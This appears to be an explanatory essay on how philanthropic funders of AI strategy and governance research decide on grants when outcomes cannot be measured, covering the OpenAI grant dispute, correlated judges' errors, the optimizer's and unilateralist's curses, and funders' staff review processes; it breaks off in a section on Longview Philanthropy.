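# How funders judge AI strategy research when results cannot be measured

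## AI strategy research and why results do not show its quality

AI strategy research is the study of which developments in artificial intelligence (AI) matter most and how governments, companies and other institutions should respond to them. It includes research on AI governance and policy. Philanthropic donors fund this research in the hope of making a catastrophe from advanced AI less likely, but they usually have to choose among applicants with no prospect of learning whether the work reduced the risk.

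The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, written for the funder in 2020, described research that would help people learn how AI may develop, which capabilities could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and which "intermediate goals" are worth pursuing. An intermediate goal is an achievable step, such as a new regulation, that might improve the eventual outcome. The funder supported such research through grants to GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives further examples. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University compiles data on AI investment and semiconductors for policymakers. The think tanks RAND and the Center for a New American Security have studied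 enforcement mechanisms built into AI chips and ways to prevent theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

Several kinds of funder support this field and related ones. Coefficient Giving is a foundation with professional staff. The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on invited outsiders, called recommenders, to evaluate applications. Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund run pooled funds and advise donors. Regranting programs give individuals a budget to grant largely on their own judgment. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, suspected that freewheeling regranting like that of 2022 had returned. Newer foundations publish calls for proposals on a theme. AI companies also fund research, mostly technical work. For example, Thinking Machines Lab offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits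 for its Tinker service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

### From application to renewal

A grant can begin with a short application. In autumn 2026, Astralis Foundation's call *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* sought work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. The first application was supposed to take under an hour. The foundation expected to reply within four weeks and decide within eight, on grants mostly between $100,000 and $2 million.

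The steps between application and renewal are easiest to follow in Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, which was not for strategy research, because the funder published them. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit AI laboratory. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and the funder responded with its own proposal. Open Philanthropy's staff visited OpenAI's office, talked with its leaders, and consulted other organizations and their own technical advisors. They planned an informal review each year and a deeper one at the end of the term. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI appeared to be "a significant positive force" for reducing risks from advanced AI, or whether the funder's involvement was helping it become one.

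That is a sensible thing to ask. It is also a question about effects on a risk nobody can measure.

### The missing feedback

An *outcome metric* measures the final effect the funder wants, which here is a lower risk of catastrophe. A *proxy measure* is something observable that stands in for that effect, such as citations or text adopted in a bill. Funders of AI strategy research have proxy measures but almost no outcome metrics.

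The catastrophes this research aims to prevent are rare. In their chapter *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff point out that extinction is by definition unique and irreversible, so there may be no past cases from which to learn what works. They contrast this with the environmental movement, which can track wildlife diversity, water quality and carbon dioxide emissions. The contrast holds less well for research than for final outcomes, because a fall in emissions does not show which think tank's report, if any, contributed to it.

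A funder also cannot credit a particular paper when a catastrophe fails to happen. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and a body of research cuts it to 0.5%, the probability of a decade without catastrophe is about 90% without the research and 95% with it. Even for the body of research as a whole, such a decade would raise the odds that it worked by a factor of only 1.05.

Even a visible success does not show how much the grant contributed. *Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened with a grant and what would have happened without it. In Campos and Schiff's illustration, Alice receives money for a line of research that might otherwise have gone to Bob. The grant's impact is how much further that line of research advances than it would have if Alice had not pursued it. If ten other teams are working on the same thing, they might have found Alice's results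 anyway, in which case the grant had much less impact than her publications suggest.

The best-documented success that Muehlhauser offers comes from nuclear policy, and even there it is hard to tell how much the research contributed. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force that produced a report on the security of the Soviet arsenal. Carnegie's president arranged for its authors, among them Ash Carter, to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later spoke of its "astounding effect". The two senators introduced a bill that Carter helped to draft, and by 2013 the resulting program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Few philanthropic grants can be traced so clearly from report to briefing to law to result. Yet a memoir that Muehlhauser quotes in a footnote records that the senators and their staff were already working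 on a similar scheme when Carter briefed them, so how much of the law's outcome to credit to the report is a matter of judgment.

The long wait for results makes this worse. In 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as great as the Industrial Revolution's, at 10% or more within 20 years. A strategy paper from that period might matter most in the 2030s, long after any decision on renewing its author's grant. Some claims can be checked sooner. Berger and Oehlsen report in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that some of the funder's early views on the pace of AI, which once felt radical, now look accurate or even conservative. That is evidence about the funder's forecasting, but it is little evidence of what its grants achieved.

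The hardest problem is that experts disagree about whether an intervention would help or harm. Muehlhauser calls this "sign uncertainty" and gives the example of tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce catastrophic risk or might increase it by favouring development in countries with lower safety standards. In his simple case, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. The expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000. If half of that 60% is instead a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value drops to (0.4 × 100) − (0.3 × 100) = 10 units, and the cost rises to $100,000 a unit. If the chances of benefit and harm are equal, the expected value is zero, however influential the work turns out to be.

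Campos and Schiff cite Lightcone Infrastructure, an organization central to the field, which closed one of its core programs because of serious doubts about whether it had done good or harm, given the ways it might have sped up AI. They also explain that proxy measures do not settle such doubts, because the choice of indicator usually depends on a view about which developments raise or lower the risk. If two grantmakers disagree about that, one can count the adoption of a regulation as a success and the other as a loss.

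Open Philanthropy practised hits-based giving, which means funding many projects likely to fail in the hope that a few large successes justify the whole. This further weakens the feedback from results, because the funder expects a run of failures and can treat it as only weak evidence against the method.

### The dispute over the OpenAI grant

The $30 million grant shows how long such a disagreement can last. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership in which Holden Karnofsky, then its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance. The grant drew immediate criticism. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that it was larger than all the funder's other AI safety grants combined and argued that OpenAI's real gain was an endorsement.

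Campos and Schiff report a later and more serious charge, that the grant contributed to OpenAI's success and so accelerated AI, leaving less time to make it safe. The defence is that without the grant, OpenAI would have raised money slightly earlier or from someone else, and AI would have progressed much as it did, but the funder would have had less say in OpenAI's approach. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, made this case. He put the probability that OpenAI would not have started up without the grant at "effectively 0%", and thought it would most likely have done its 2019 fundraising earlier. He also conceded that influence from a board seat is hard to establish.

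A commenter in the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* replied that frontier research is partly luck, like drawing from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of yielding a model impressive enough to attract large investors. $30 million alone then gives about a 26% chance of success. If OpenAI already had $100 million to spend, the extra 30 draws would raise its chance from about 63% to 73%. If it could count on $1 billion, they would add almost nothing. Another comment in the thread noted that OpenAI's first funders had pledged up to $1 billion, and rejected the urn analogy because investors in a comparable laboratory had paid for a good story and smaller milestones along the way.

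The argument therefore depends on how much other money OpenAI could have drawn on without the grant, and whether its investors would have waited for a breakthrough. More data about OpenAI's later success would not answer either question, or show what the laboratory would have done about safety without Karnofsky on its board. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023, almost six years after the grant, Karnofsky agreed that faster progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he did not accept that OpenAI had been a negative force. He said it had set some important precedents and called the matter "highly debatable". The funder had meant to ask about this same matter at renewal.

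### One strategy paper over five years

The OpenAI grant was unusually large, and the funder had a seat on OpenAI's board. An ordinary strategy grant leaves less evidence of its effects. Suppose a researcher receives $200,000 over two years to study whether countries that host large data centres should require operators to report the biggest AI training runs, and that everything goes well.

| Time | What the funder can observe | What it cannot observe |
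|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | A draft and reviewers' comments | Whether the argument will hold for AI systems that do not exist yet |
| Year 2 | Publication, downloads, a few citations | Whether another team would have published much the same thing |
| Year 3 | Requests for briefings from two ministries | Whether officials changed their minds or wanted support for a view they already held |
| Year 4 | A bill with a clause close to the paper's wording | Whether the drafters would have written that clause anyway |
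| Year 5 | A law in force, and reports from operators | Whether the reports avert an accident, or the rule makes one likelier elsewhere |

The funder decides on renewal at the end of year 2, when it has a publication and a few citations. With effort, it could narrow some of the gaps in its evidence, for instance by asking the drafters where their clause came from. But it will never observe how the same five years would have gone without the paper, including any accident the paper prevented.

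The table also fails to separate three questions that people often confuse: whether the research is correct, whether anyone used it, and whether its use did good. Lawmakers may never read a sound analysis, or may base a statute on a mistaken one. Our imagined researcher could be right that reporting is feasible and cheap, see the rule adopted, and still do harm if developers respond by moving to countries with laxer standards.

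Correctness is the easiest quality to check, through review or later evidence, but a funder may still be left with conflicting findings. Berger and Oehlsen describe two papers from groups that Open Philanthropy had funded. In one, researchers found that AI language models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens. In the other, RAND researchers found that the models of the time did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. The two teams studied somewhat different conditions, so both may have been right, but a government official seeking advice would have drawn opposite lessons from them.

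Nearly all the available proxy measures track whether people use the work. The successes that Open Philanthropy listed in 2025, drawn from across its AI safety grants, are a fair sample. Evaluators test new models for cybersecurity risks with a benchmark that Open Philanthropy funded. The British government and the International AI Safety Report have cited Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. A training program reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. Open Philanthropy presents these as evidence that philanthropy can reduce the worst risks from AI. They are good evidence that people wanted the work, which matters because a policy paper nobody reads can hardly have reduced any risk, but they do not show that the risk fell. To conclude that it did, a funder has to assume that using the work lowers risk rather than raises it, and that assumption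 rests on somebody's opinion.

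## How much several opinions are worth when judges share errors

A funder that has to rely on opinion can collect several opinions. Five people who read the same application will make somewhat different mistakes, so averaging their scores cancels part of the error. The size of that part depends on the *error correlation* (ρ), the degree to which two judges tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same application. Their errors are unrelated when ρ = 0, while a second judge adds nothing when ρ = 1 because both always make the same mistake.

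### The effective number of judges

Suppose each judge's score equals the project's true quality plus an error. The errors average zero over many applications, each judge's errors have the same variance σ² (the average squared error), and every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ. The average of n scores is then off by the sum of the n errors divided by n. The variance of that sum has n terms of σ², one for each judge, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each judge paired with each of the others. Dividing by n² gives:

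variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With m independent judges the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the panel is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This result comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), who called the upper bounds "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*.

| Judges on the panel | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
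|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.14 | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.57 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth 1.67 independent judges, and a panel of such judges is never worth more than 2, however large it is. This is because each judge's error has a private part and a part that all the judges share. The shared part has variance ρσ², where ρ is the correlation and σ² is the variance of each judge's error. Averaging over a larger panel shrinks the private part towards zero but does not reduce the shared part.

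An extra judge from the same background therefore adds little. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) say in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* that the information gained from one more correlated expert is "usually very little". At ρ = 0.5, going from four judges to five raises the panel's worth from 1.60 independent judges to 1.67. If the fifth judge were equally good but made unrelated errors, the panel would be worth 2.6, provided the funder gave that judge's opinion suitable extra weight. An outsider whose errors were unrelated to the panel's could have 15 times the insiders' error variance, or typical errors almost four times as large, and still add as much as a fifth insider. This is a strong argument for consulting people outside the field, although an outsider who knows nothing about AI policy might well make even larger errors.

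### What makes judges err together

Judges share errors when they learned the same methods, read the same sources or know one another's verdicts. Broomell and Budescu modeled the first two causes in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*. In their model, each expert's opinion is a weighted average of the available pieces of evidence plus random noise. Over most of the range they examined, overlap in the evidence increased agreement among experts more than similarity in how they weighted it.

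They tested the model on 16 self-described experts from fantasy baseball leagues, who valued players using only the statistics they received. In the group whose statistics overlapped most, with an average correlation of 0.74, the experts' valuations correlated at 0.88. In the group whose statistics overlapped least, with an average correlation of 0.27, the valuations correlated at 0.61. The groups were tiny, and that last group judged pitchers while the others judged batters. Still, the order of the four groups matched the model's predictions.

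For a funder, this suggests that five evaluators who read the same application and phone the same two references will agree a good deal even if their priorities differ. Having each evaluator seek out separate evidence might reduce this agreement more than choosing evaluators with different tastes. But the model assumes that nobody gives a piece of evidence negative weight, so everyone agrees on which facts count in a project's favour. Evaluators of AI strategy may not agree on this, since people dispute whether tighter regulation helps or harms. Differences of outlook could therefore matter far more here than they did for baseball.

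Judges who know another judge's verdict may agree with it without having any new evidence. A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety work among other causes, gives an example in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*. Several donors had said they funded a project because they were confident the fund would do so anyway and they could move faster. In several of those cases, the fund had already turned the project down. Because these donors were guessing at the fund's opinion, it would have been a mistake to count their support as independent judgments of the projects.

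A funder cannot calculate ρ, the correlation between judges' errors, from their scores alone. Two judges may agree because they share errors or because they are both right. Suppose their scores correlate at 0.6. If true quality varies among applications as much as each judge's errors do, the scores would correlate at 0.5 even if the errors were unrelated, so ρ is only 0.2. If true quality accounts for a quarter of the variation in scores, ρ is about 0.47. Five judges would be worth 2.8 independent ones in the first case and 1.7 in the second. To tell the cases apart, the funder would need to know how good the projects really were.

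Studies of expert review in science funding have found that reviewers disagree substantially. This limits how much error they can share, but it also suggests that each reviewer's judgment contains a lot of error.

### Why the top-scored applications disappoint

Even an unbiased panel will, on average, overestimate the projects it picks. A high score can come from a good project, an overestimate or both, so choosing the highest scores also selects for overestimates. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

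*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a calculation for options that all have a true value of zero, when the errors in estimating them have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average 0.85 among three options and about 2 among 30, all of it error. A funder that receives more applications has a better chance of finding an excellent one, but its top score is also likely to be more inflated. The effect is weaker when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* replaced some of their simulated figures, but the corrected ones still showed that the chosen option was overestimated by less when the true values were further apart.

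Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each score back towards what one would have expected before seeing it. With bell-shaped distributions, the expected quality of a project is:

expected quality = average + (score − average) × (variance of true quality) / (variance of true quality + variance of error)

If true quality and judging error have equal variance, the last fraction is one half, so a project that scores two units above average has an expected quality one unit above average. A panel's scores need less adjustment toward the average because combining opinions reduces the error, but shared errors reduce this benefit. With five independent judges, the fraction rises to 5/6, and a mean score two units above average implies an expected quality 1.67 units above average. With five judges whose errors are correlated at ρ = 0.5, the fraction is only 0.625 and the expected quality is 1.25 units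 above average. A funder that treated these correlated judges as independent would overestimate how far the project's expected quality is above average by a third.

If every score is equally noisy, this correction doesn't change the ranking, but it still matters for deciding whether even the top applicant is worth funding or whether to keep some of the money for next year. When some scores are noisier than others, the correction can change the order. For example, a well-known researcher might have a score of two with an error variance equal to the variance of true quality, while a newcomer has a score of three with an error variance four times as large. Their expected qualities are 1 and 0.6, so the well-known researcher ranks higher despite the lower score. This is a legitimate reason to prefer applicants one knows, but a funder could also use it as an excuse never to look hard at anyone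 else. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests that where more checking is possible, it should go first to the options that look best, which would at least mean checking the newcomer's score properly.

Other commenters object that the correction needs a *prior*, meaning a view of how quality varies among projects before anyone scores them, and that it is not obvious where to get one. This is a serious problem for AI strategy research because funders have no record of how much good similar papers did, whereas a lender can look up how often similar loans defaulted. The size of the correction is therefore a matter of judgment, but its direction is clear. A funder that makes no correction is implicitly assuming that its judges make no errors.

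### Averages and champions

So far the panel has averaged its scores, but averaging has a drawback when a few projects do most of the good. Suppose three judges give one project scores of 9, 2 and 2 out of ten, and another project 5, 5 and 5. The averages are 4.33 and 5, so the second project wins. If the funder instead lets any judge who feels strongly enough champion a project, the first project wins because one judge gave it a 9.

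Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for relying on champions in a 2016 essay on hits-based giving for Open Philanthropy. He compared a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths with one that has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. The expected value is the same, and he argued that philanthropists should be willing to back the second kind, even when the chance of failure is above 90%. He cited the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, as a success that could have made up for many failures. He acknowledged that such examples may reflect survivorship bias, since people remember the successes.

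According to Karnofsky, a compromise among many people with different perspectives is likely to be defensible but unlikely to be extraordinary. The best opportunities may depend on an unusual view that takes years of context to appreciate and that its holder cannot fully explain to a committee. He therefore wanted as few people as possible to make decisions and, in the long run, to defer to the staff member who knew most about each cause. In another essay that year, *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that Open Philanthropy had explicitly designed its process to give major weight to the views of individual leaders and program officers.

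The strength of this argument depends on what the scores mean. Suppose that every three points on the scale multiply a project's value by ten, so that a 9 stands for 1,000 units of benefit, a 5 for about 46 and a 2 for about 5. The project with the champion then has the higher expected value if the funder sees more than about a 4% chance that the champion is right and the other two are wrong. Averaging the three scores hides this because it gives the step from 8 to 9 the same weight as the step from 2 to 3. A funder could fix part of the problem without a champion rule by asking judges to estimate value directly and averaging those estimates.

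Now suppose the two sceptics gave a score of 2 because they think the project would do 1,000 units of harm. The funder would need to be over 52% confident in the champion. Karnofsky's comparison of the two $1 million grants leaves out this possibility, because the worst outcome in it is that a grant achieves nothing. Elsewhere in the essay, he recommends that funders decide how cautious to be by considering how much damage a project could do if it were misguided.

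The same disagreement appears in the comments on *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*. One commenter imagines 100 projects, of which one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do almost nothing. Funding them all yields a net gain of 600 units, and cautious screening might miss the best one. If instead two projects each do 1,000 units of good and three each do 1,000 units of harm, funding everything produces a net loss of 1,000. The commenter suspects that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm. That is nearly always true for investors in a software company, who can lose only what they put in. It is much less obvious for research meant to influence how governments regulate AI, where experts cannot agree on which policies are harmful.

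Karnofsky also acknowledged a risk that bears directly on ρ. He wrote that he was friends with, and lived with, people who had similar interests, and that without their advice he would lose some of the opinions he valued most. His safeguards included disclosing relationships and seeking out the best counterarguments. These may well help, but if a champion's friends all support a grant, the grant has fewer independent opinions behind it than the number of supporters suggests.

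### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) make the main theoretical case against the champion rule in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider several people who all want to do good and can each carry out an initiative alone. If the initiative is harmful, it goes ahead as soon as one of them mistakenly thinks otherwise. Such a mistake becomes more likely as the number of people grows, even if nobody is selfish or biased.

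An applicant rejected by one funder can ask another, and a single yes may be enough to fund the project. Suppose a project's true value is −1, the error in each funder's estimate has a standard deviation of 1, and funders support anything they estimate to be above zero. A single funder would make this harmful grant 16% of the time. With five independent funders, any of whom can make the grant, the chance is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. If the five decided by majority vote, it would be about 3%.

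Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors are independent. The next table adds the case in which errors correlate at 0.5, and the opposite mistake of turning down a project whose true value is +1.

| Who decides | Harmful project funded, ρ = 0 | Harmful project funded, ρ = 0.5 | Good project rejected, ρ = 0 | Good project rejected, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
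| Average of five judges | 1.3% | 9.8% | 1.3% | 9.8% |
| Any one of five judges | 58% | 41% | 0.01% | 1.5% |

If any one judge can fund a project alone, a good project will almost certainly be funded, and a harmful one has roughly even odds. Shared errors make averaging the judges' opinions much less reliable. They also make the unilateralist's curse somewhat milder, because when five judges think alike, it is less likely that at least one of them will favor a harmful project.

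As one remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose that each person act only when their estimate exceeds a threshold above zero. If the true values of initiatives also follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 when two people can act and about 1 when four can. Another remedy is to share evidence before deciding. This helps funders catch what others have missed, such as a reference who has had a bad experience with the applicant, but it tends to make their remaining errors more alike. The grantmaker from the Long-Term Future Fund accepts this trade-off, writing that well-coordinated grantmakers may be more likely to make correlated errors and that a network of independent funders could be better at finding unusual projects. One of the fund's own examples shows a drawback of caution. The fund was still looking into some worries about an applicant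 when another funder made the grant without, as far as the grantmaker could tell, similar checks. None of the worries seems to have materialized.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity. Many advances came from people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote on the leak among those with access to them. They suggest, however, that the successes may be more memorable than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential to authority that some excess of unilateral action did them good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, takes up their concession. Whether AI strategy funding today has too much deference or too little is an empirical question that depends partly on how much funders' opinions overlap.

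The curse also works in reverse. When every committee member has a veto, the most pessimistic member decides, and the committee rejects too many good projects. Something similar happens when a project needs money from several funders and cannot start until all of them agree. A funder therefore cannot escape the problem just by adding more approvals, because a unanimous committee is cautious but still depends on a single extreme opinion, as much as when one champion can approve a project alone.

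### When experience produces skill

A funder might reasonably let one person decide if that person had proved to be an unusually good judge. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when experience makes people good judges. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied how firefighters and nurses make good decisions quickly. To their surprise, they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid clues to what will happen, and people must be able to learn those clues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

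An experienced fire commander can sense that a building is about to collapse, because there are usually early signs and the commander has seen many fires. Nurses in intensive care can often spot infection in newborns before blood tests do. Long-term political forecasters don't have such reliable signs to learn from. Kahneman and Klein cite research by Philip Tetlock in which highly educated experts forecast long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Judging whether a paper on AI governance will reduce the risk of catastrophe looks much more like political forecasting, because it involves predicting political events and the feedback is slow and ambiguous.

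Grantmakers are still likely to be good at some parts of their job. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal. An accountant may be expert at checking invoices and much less so at detecting fraud. Grantmakers find out within a year or two whether a researcher finished the promised report, whether other specialists found mistakes in it and whether anyone asked for a briefing. With enough grants, they could become skilled at predicting all of these. The danger is that success at these short-term predictions will give them confidence in their long-term ones that may not be deserved.

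A judge's confidence is a poor guide to whether the judgment is sound. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he understood each of them. Feedback from the training school showed that his unit's assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling persisted. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often comes from how well the pieces of evidence fit together, whatever their quality, so flimsy, redundant evidence tends to make people too sure of themselves. Five references from the same circle of friends are a good example.

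Feedback can even be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so infected them. A prominent funder faces a milder version of this problem. If its grant to an organization persuades other donors to give and talented people to apply to work there, the organization will flourish partly because the funder chose it, and the funder may conclude that it judged the organization's merits correctly.

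Where the clues are weak, simple statistical formulas often do better than experts, chiefly because they are consistent. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons in which formulas did better in 63, human judges did better in 8, and the rest showed no clear difference. But building such a formula takes many similar cases and a reliable measure of success, and funders of AI strategy research have no such measure. Klein's *premortem* is more practical. A team imagines that its plan has failed badly, and each member writes down reasons why. This makes it easier for people to voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves, which is useful whether the funder averages the judges' scores or lets one champion make the final decision.

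### How slowly a track record informs

Even if funders could recognize hits with certainty, it would take a long time to identify the people who are good at finding them. Suppose an ordinary grantmaker has a 10% hit rate and an excellent one has 20%. A funder wants a test that would wrongly call an ordinary grantmaker excellent only 5% of the time, and would correctly identify an excellent one 80% of the time. With the usual normal approximation, the number of grants it needs is:

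n = [(1.645 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.842 × √(0.2 × 0.8)) / (0.2 − 0.1)]² ≈ 69

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. Among 69 grants, the ordinary grantmaker would average about 7 hits and the excellent one about 14, with the dividing line at about 11. Someone who makes ten grants a year would need almost seven years to make 69, and the funder would then have to wait for the last few to produce results.

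The figure holds only if the funder already knows the ordinary hit rate. Comparing two grantmakers under the same standards would take about 157 grants from each. If hits are rarer, with an ordinary rate of 1% and an excellent rate of 2%, even the first test takes almost 800 grants.

A funder can become more confident in grantmakers who do well without waiting for a formal test, but only a little more confident. An excellent grantmaker with a 20% hit rate will average four hits in 20 grants, yet seeing exactly four multiplies the odds that a grantmaker is excellent rather than ordinary by only 2.4. An ordinary grantmaker will get four or more hits about 13% of the time, and among ten ordinary grantmakers there is a 76% chance that at least one will. A funder that gives the biggest budget to whoever has the best record is choosing the highest of several noisy scores, so the optimizer's curse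 applies to its choice of judge as it does to its choice of applications.

These numbers hold only if everyone can tell a hit from a miss. Suppose the funder overlooks a fifth of the real hits and mistakes a tenth of the other grants for hits. An ordinary grantmaker will then appear to have a hit rate of 17% and an excellent one 24%. The difference between them shrinks from ten percentage points to seven and the noise grows, so the funder needs about 195 grants instead of 69 to tell them apart.

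## How funders with staff investigators decide

Funders with professional staff give individuals a great deal of say, even though few grantmakers build a record long enough to prove that they choose well. At Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), an investigator examines a possible grant and makes the case for it, and a few colleagues decide largely based on that case. The funders differ in how many colleagues must agree and what happens when they disagree.

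### Approval at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* explains that its investigators identify most grantees directly and that open calls are occasional. An investigator talks to a promising person or organization and, if interested, writes a short case for the grant and shares it with a group that includes their manager or another senior colleague. If the senior staff agree, the investigator looks into the details, which typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time.

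The investigator then sends a longer write-up to their manager and senior leaders, who usually decide within a week or two. An outside body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, through which the funder's main donors give, still has to do legal checks and formally approve the grant. But over 99.5% of the grants that reached this stage have been paid, and in most of the other cases the grantee asked to cancel or postpone.

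Senior staff can therefore overrule an investigator, but the funder has long wanted them to do so sparingly. Toner's *Our Grantmaking So Far* describes a "50/40/10 rule" that Open Philanthropy was using by March 2017. Senior staff had to understand and support the case for at least half of each program officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, it was enough that they could easily imagine supporting the grant if they knew more. The last 10% was "discretionary" and needed only basic checks. A program officer with $20 million to give could put $10 million into grants that senior staff did not find persuasive, including $2 million with hardly any review. Some senior program staff still have a small discretionary pool.

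Muehlhauser wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* (lukeprog is his forum username) that funding recommendations had "never been made by majority vote" and that even the AI staff often disagreed about which grants were good enough. This chain looks much as it did in 2017, but the person at the top has changed. Emily Oehlsen, the funder's president, has overseen its AI work since March 2025.

Outsiders see little of the reasoning. Investigators at Open Philanthropy fill in an internal template for each grant, but by 2017 the funder had stopped publishing a detailed account of every one. Its communications staff draft a public description, which the investigator reviews and approves, according to *Our process for publishing grant pages*. The public list of grants has also become less complete. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, wrote that the public database generally leaves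 out grants paid for by donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15% of the money the funder raised or directed in 2024. Berger also wrote that the funder might retire the database.

### The criteria for AI governance proposals

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, opened its first call for proposals on AI governance in July 2024. The published *Request for Proposals* gives applicants a list of six criteria.

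| Criterion | What the funder wants to know |
|---|---|
| Theory of change | Is there a plausible way for the project to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, and do the planned activities fit it? |
| Track record | Has the applicant managed similar projects well, or shown other signs of promise? |
| Strategic judgment | Does the applicant make well-thought-out decisions under uncertainty and explain their reasoning openly? |
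| Project risks | Has the applicant spotted the most important ways the project could fail or do harm? |
| Cost-effectiveness | Is the budget reasonable, counting the time the project will take from other people? |
| Scale | Would a first grant of roughly $200,000 to $2 million a year, for one or two years, suit the project? |

The funder adds, "We evaluate applications holistically." The criteria have no weights, so two reviewers can agree about every one of them and still disagree about the grant. For example, an applicant might score 8 out of 10 for track record and 4 for theory of change, with a pass mark of 6. A reviewer who gives track record 70% of the weight would approve the grant with a score of 6.8, while one who gives it 30% would reject it with a score of 5.2. There is a reasonable case for leaving the weights open, since a good track record can't make up for a harmful plan,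 and nobody has the outcome data to work out the right weights. But applicants can't tell which weighting their reviewers will use.

The first stage was an expression of interest that took about an hour to write. Reviewers looked mainly at theory of change, track record and strategic judgment, and sometimes consulted outside advisers. Strategic judgment is the criterion most open to influence from a reviewer's own opinions, because it is hard to recognize good judgment about AI strategy without a view of what good strategy is. The funder told applicants in its call that familiarity with its broad perspective would likely improve their odds, though it also expected many strong applicants to hold quite different views. Most rejected applicants got no feedback. Successful applicants usually spent another two to six hours on a full proposal before an investigator took over.

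Coefficient Giving closed the call on January 25, 2026. It expects to increase its spending on AI governance but has moved more staff time into finding and filling gaps itself. It will probably hold more calls but hasn't set dates. For now, a strategy researcher's chances of funding depend more on whether an investigator already knows of them or thinks their topic is one of the gaps.

Muehlhauser's own account shows how much the search for grants depends on who conducts it. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he wrote that the funder had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good governance grants because few people shared its concern for the very long-run future, nobody knew which intermediate goals were worth pursuing, and it was hard to define research projects on that question for people who did not share the concern. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing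 possible goals with other veterans of the field and found very little consensus on which would do more good than harm. In a footnote, he added that the funder did not need expert consensus before committing large sums to a goal. That policy is defensible, since consensus might never come. It also means that when a proposal's theory of change looks strong to one veteran and harmful to another, whether it gets funded depends on which of them works for the funder.

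### Longview's two supporters and its predictions

Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes a longlist from its research team and a network of experts, followed by a two-part investigation. The first part covers the grant's likely effects, the competence of the people involved, what would happen without the money and how the grant might fail. The second part resolves any remaining questions. Longview recommends the grant to the donors it advises if at least two members of its team consider it exceptional.

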